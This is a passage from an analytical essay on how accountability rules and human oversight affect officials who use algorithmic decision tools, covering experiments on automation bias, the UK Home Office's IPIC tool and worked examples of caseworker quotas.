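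That is some of the best support for Winograd's idea that felt responsibility and care go together. But it is only a correlation, and in the pilots' case the researchers found it by looking back through their data. A conscientious pilot would probably both check her instruments and tell a researcher she feels accountable.

A later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 students an aid for telling friends from enemies in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. Accountability seems to help most when the aid is less reliable. The evidence is thin, however. Wilkins remarks in an Arizona State University thesis that most research on accountability has studied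 how people deal with other people, and that surprisingly little has studied how they deal with automation.

### Answering for reasons or for results

Studies of people judging without a machine have looked more closely at what people should be accountable for. Process accountability requires people to justify how they made a decision, while outcome accountability requires them to answer for how it turned out. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates compared the two in 1996. People who expected to justify their procedure made better-calibrated judgements, meaning that their confidence was closer to how often they were right. Expecting to be evaluated only on results did not improve calibration and, if anything, made judgements more erratic.

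A few years earlier, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw had studied people who had already invested in a product that was doing badly. Those who expected to be judged on how they made their decision were less inclined to keep investing than those who expected to be judged on the outcome. People judged on the outcome have a reason to keep hoping for one that proves them right.

Outcome accountability can also make decisions worse because results depend partly on luck. Suppose a careful clerk gets 5% of her cases wrong and a careless one gets 10% wrong. Their manager learns the true result in 20 cases for each clerk and reprimands anyone with two or more errors. The chance that the careful clerk gets a reprimand is

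1 − 0.95²⁰ − 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.26

and the chance that the careless clerk escapes one is

0.9²⁰ + 20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.39

After a few unfair reprimands, a careful clerk may well stop trying to decide correctly and try instead to avoid results that anyone will notice. If nobody checks refusals, she will refuse more.

This complicates Winograd's appeal to results. Outcome accountability can damage the commitment to results that he wanted, even though rewarding and punishing people for results is an obvious way to encourage it. A clerk who cares whether the man from intensive care gets his money wants to know if she was wrong about him, while a clerk who will lose a bonus for being wrong would rather not find out.

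In these experiments, process accountability meant having to explain how one had thought about a problem. This differs from the rule-application view, although both concern procedure. A clerk who is accountable in this way has to explain why refusing this particular man was sensible, and "he missed the assessment" doesn't explain that. The same answer is enough for a clerk who only has to show that she followed the manual. Agencies often ask only whether staff followed the manual, but call this process accountability.

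Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research in 1999 and concluded that only special kinds of accountability make people think harder and more self-critically. Accountability works best when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience with a legitimate reason to ask. The audience should care about accuracy, and about process more than particular outcomes, and people should not know what it wants to hear. If they do know, they tend to say whatever will please it. For example, a clerk whose supervisor complains about every override knows that the supervisor wants her to follow the system.

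Bart de Langhe and colleagues found in 2011 that process accountability improved judgement when each piece of evidence added to or subtracted from the answer, but not when the meaning of one piece depended on another. The hard cases at the benefits office are probably of the second type, because what a missed assessment means depends on whether the man was at home or unconscious. Sluga's dissertation, *Hour of Judgment*, whose experiments range from puzzles to loan officers' decisions, leaves open whether the effects are robust or depend on conditions researchers do not yet understand well.

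Tetlock's later results were different again. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (2017), Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their process, their outcomes, both or neither. Accountable forecasters did better than the others. Those who answered for outcomes were more accurate than those who answered for process, and the gap grew over time. But answering for process led people to share knowledge that made others more accurate. Answering for both gave some of each advantage.

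Forecasters in a tournament make many predictions, and the outcomes eventually become known. Their scores therefore reflect skill more than luck, and timidity cannot easily improve them because every prediction counts. Judging a benefits clerk on results seldom has either advantage. It could have both if her office regularly reinvestigated a random sample of claims, including ones nobody had complained about. Until then, the older findings are the better guide to what judging her on results would do.

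### Professionals and a biased recommender

Agencies usually rely on the presence of a person to catch a system's mistakes, but say little about what that person must answer for. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this approach with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The "applicants" were 528 ordinary people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, and earned more if the person chosen had done many sums or repaid a lot.

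Some professionals decided alone. Some saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. Others saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians. Human oversight therefore did not stop the biased tool from affecting decisions, even though the overseers knew about the bias.

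The overseers chose the applicant whom the AI preferred only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024) says that they "largely ignored AI advice". Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the overseers showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals also departed from the advice partly to suit their own preferences. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) correctly reports that overseers were just as likely to follow AI advice whether or not it was fair, but this summary could give the impression that they deferred to the AI.

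These findings fit together if the biased AI pulled the professionals slightly towards men in every pair. That would change the totals, although each professional may feel, almost correctly, that she made up her own mind. The bias would be hard to detect by reviewing individual decisions, so somebody has to count how often men and women are chosen across many of them.

Most professionals would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, whether or not it was fair. Despite their financial stake in the result, they did no better with advice than without it. However, the models were apparently trained on the same applicants they then graded, so their advice would probably have been less valuable for new applicants.

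Hiring decisions do not always turn out this way. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes an American experiment in which people picked three of five candidates for interview, with simulated AI suggestions in every round but the first. When the suggestions were severely biased, participants followed them about 90% of the time. The qualified candidates had equal credentials, so following the AI gave people a way to choose and did not mean passing over a better-qualified candidate. In the European experiment, the applicants differed in income, education and interview score, so the professionals had other grounds for choosing. Bias in the American experiment fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to reveal unconscious associations, a modest reduction from an inexpensive measure.

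The European researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals, who said they would follow a biased instruction from their employer even if they could see that the AI favoured certain people (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). This is closer to Winograd's clerk than any of their choices in the experiment. They deferred to the employer, and a better screen would not change that.

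### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another remedy has the clerk record her own answer before she sees the machine's, and then make a final decision. If her first answer is sincere, she cannot use the output as a substitute for reading the file.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, tested three designs meant to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. The 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before seeing the suggestion, some had to ask for it and some had to wait for it. Taken together, the designs reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions more than simply showing the suggestion with an explanation did, but they did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. An agency that chooses software by asking staff which version they like may therefore reject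 the version that best reduces over-reliance.

*Who Goes First?* (2022), by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, tested the same order with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional reading first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. They apparently came to see the written answer as their own and defended it, a kind of responsibility that doesn't necessarily help the patient.

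On this evidence, the method suits tasks where the machine's advice leads people into error more often than it corrects them, and could do harm where the machine is usually more accurate than they are. Answering first did not slow the radiologists down, which is encouraging, but they would have read the X-ray anyway. A clerk who now accepts a refusal without opening the file would need extra time to read it.

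Whether or not it improves decisions, recording first answers also lets an agency distinguish a clerk who agreed with the program from one who gave in to it. An override rate cannot do this, because both clerks leave the output unchanged.

### Does oversight correct the tool or excuse it?

Laws requiring human oversight assume that people can do what these experiments suggest is difficult. Ben Green made this objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, while others required human discretion or meaningful human involvement. Green argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies make faulty tools look acceptable. An agency can answer any complaint about its algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final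 say, then blame that official when something goes wrong.

An experiment by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2018) suggests that this reassurance works on the users of a tool too. People were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm's forecasts if they could adjust them even slightly, and allowing larger adjustments made little difference. Their forecasts improved because the algorithm was better than they were. With a bad algorithm, the same small concession would lead people to accept forecasts they should reject.

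Green wanted to replace human oversight with institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and produce evidence that the proposed human checks work. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and could reject it.

Other writers accept much of Green's evidence but draw different conclusions. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), point out that correcting errors is only one of the jobs a person in an automated process may do. The person may also slow the process down, explain it or treat those affected with some dignity, so failing to correct errors would not show that the person is useless. This is fair, but someone who has lost their income will probably care most about getting the error corrected.

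Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) argued that oversight can be effective if the overseer has the power to intervene, enough understanding of the situation, self-control and suitable intentions. These conditions resemble those that decide whether a clerk has an excuse, because a person with a good excuse for missing an error was in no position to catch it. On their view, the fault lies in how agencies set up oversight. The Allegheny call workers' experience partly supports this view, because they often caught bad scores.

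Gaudeul and colleagues agree with Green that institutions must do more, but add that his remedy could fail in the same way as the overseers. An organisation with biased norms is unlikely to set up fair oversight of itself. Robodebt illustrates the risk, since the Australian cabinet approved it based on a misleading proposal. Green's requirement for evidence is therefore more useful than his requirement for approval, provided someone outside the agency can inspect the evidence.

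### Reasons for rejecting, none for accepting

The British Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends action in immigration enforcement cases. The Guardian reported in November 2024 that officials who rejected a recommendation had to explain why in writing, while those who accepted one did not. Campaigners said this would encourage officials to rubber-stamp the recommendations.

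Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* challenges IPIC and a second tool used in immigration enforcement. The campaign group filed it with the data-protection regulator on 18 August 2025. A supporter of the complaint who has clients in immigration cases told Privacy International that officials sometimes accepted IPIC's recommendations "without any reasons given". This would be expected if officials don't have to enter reasons on the form. They may still have thought about those cases, but nobody could use the record to show it.

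Asking officials for reasons only when they reject the tool's advice makes agreeing easier, much as the text box did in Polish job centres. It also produces misleading records, because the Home Office can learn a lot from them about the errors officials caught but nothing about the errors they let through.

The obvious remedy is to require officials to justify accepting a tool's advice as fully as rejecting it. Gaudeul and colleagues had seen professionals override a fair AI to suit their own preferences, so they recommend that organisations document and monitor overrides and require explanations for them. Their worry is sensible, and dropping the explanation for rejections would not address it. But checking only overrides would miss an official who can satisfy a prejudice by accepting the tool's advice, so the case for explanations applies to both decisions.

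Newer asylum tools give caseworkers no recommendation to override, but they can leave out evidence. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) criticises two Home Office tools that write text for caseworkers to read before they decide. According to the campaign group, caseworkers have no duty to check this text against the original material, and the main oversight mechanism is a feedback inbox. If a summary leaves out a hospital letter, a caseworker may judge the case conscientiously without the decisive fact, and she cannot know this unless she opens the original.

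### A day with 120 cases

Equal reasons take time, and an office that does not provide the time may make things worse. Suppose a clerk has 120 cases to finish in a 480-minute day. Accepting the program's output takes 3 minutes and overriding it takes 23, including the written explanation. If she accepts everything she needs 360 minutes, which leaves 120. Each override takes 20 minutes longer than an acceptance, so she can afford

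120 / 20 = 6

overrides. If 8% of the outputs are wrong, about 10 of the day's cases need one. Even if she spots every error in the first three minutes, the quota forces her to send out about four decisions that she knows are wrong. Her agency could train her, give her a working button and ask her to care about results, and there would still be about four.

Suppose the agency reads the criticism of the Home Office and asks for reasons for acceptances as well. If giving reasons takes one minute per case, each acceptance takes 4 minutes, and 120 acceptances fill the whole day, leaving her no time for overrides.

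| Arrangement | Overrides she can afford | Overrides needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 120 cases, reasons for rejecting only | 6 | About 10 |
| 120 cases, plus one minute of reasons for accepting | 0 | About 10 |
| 120 cases, with overrides cut to 15 minutes | 10 | About 10 |
| 104 cases, reasons for rejecting only | 8 | About 8 |

Cutting the quota to 104 cases reduces the agency's output by 13%, while shortening the override form has almost no effect on output. The agency could also require reasons for every decision, whichever way the clerk decides, but even with the one-minute note the quota would have to fall to about 87 cases. Requiring reasons in a random tenth of all cases instead would take at most 12 minutes a day and leave time for five overrides. Unlike the present arrangement, it would also give the agency a fair sample of the clerk's reasoning.

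With these invented figures, managers who rely on complaints from staff could miss the problem with the quota. A clerk who notices only 60% of the errors wants to make about six overrides a day and has time for six, so she will say that the quota is fine. Only the colleague who notices every error will run out of time, and she will look slow in the records.

### Feedback, records and an owner for the rule

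The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed wanted to know whether decisions made with the AI turned out to be correct. The researchers explain that this is hard to provide because it can take years to learn whether a borrower repays or a new employee does well, the result may have little to do with the decision, and nobody learns what would have happened to the person who was turned down. Refused benefit claims have the same problem. An agency could reduce it by having an experienced official decide a random sample of files afresh, without seeing the program's output or the clerk's decision, and sending her answer to the clerk and the developer. This would be faster than waiting for appeals, and the sample would include people who never complained.

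Feedback of this kind depends on records, and records affect the people who keep them. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those thought the changes were positive. One respondent said staff "became more serious about the need for documenting what is relevant". But 23 reported that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping, and one described people making mass changes to information to fit their performance targets, then changing it back after the audit.

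The survey recruited people with software experience through an online platform, and they were often describing their colleagues, so 23% is not the rate at which staff evade records. The account of altered data is a single report, but it fits the research on accountability, because staff who know what an auditor wants to see have a reason to produce it. An agency that asks clerks for a reason in every case can expect some of them to paste in a stock sentence. Reading a few files closely would probably discourage this better than requiring a written reason in every file.

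Somebody also needs to act on what the records show. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) argues that human review at the end of a process cannot correct choices that officials made when they set a system's objectives. He wants limits set before deployment on what a system may pursue, which data it may use and when it may act alone. He says less about who should answer for those limits afterwards. A named owner of the rule would fill this gap, as long as the owner has the authority to change it and does not become one more person to blame, like the overseer with no staff and no power.

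The case for an owner rests mainly on argument, but the clerk example illustrates what an owner could achieve. Suppose that half of the program's errors concern people who missed an assessment because they were in hospital. The clerk has time for six overrides a day, too few to correct all the errors. If an owner reads the explanations, notices the recurring reason and adds an exception to the rule, the error rate falls from 8% to 4%. The clerk then needs to make about five overrides a day, which she has time to do.
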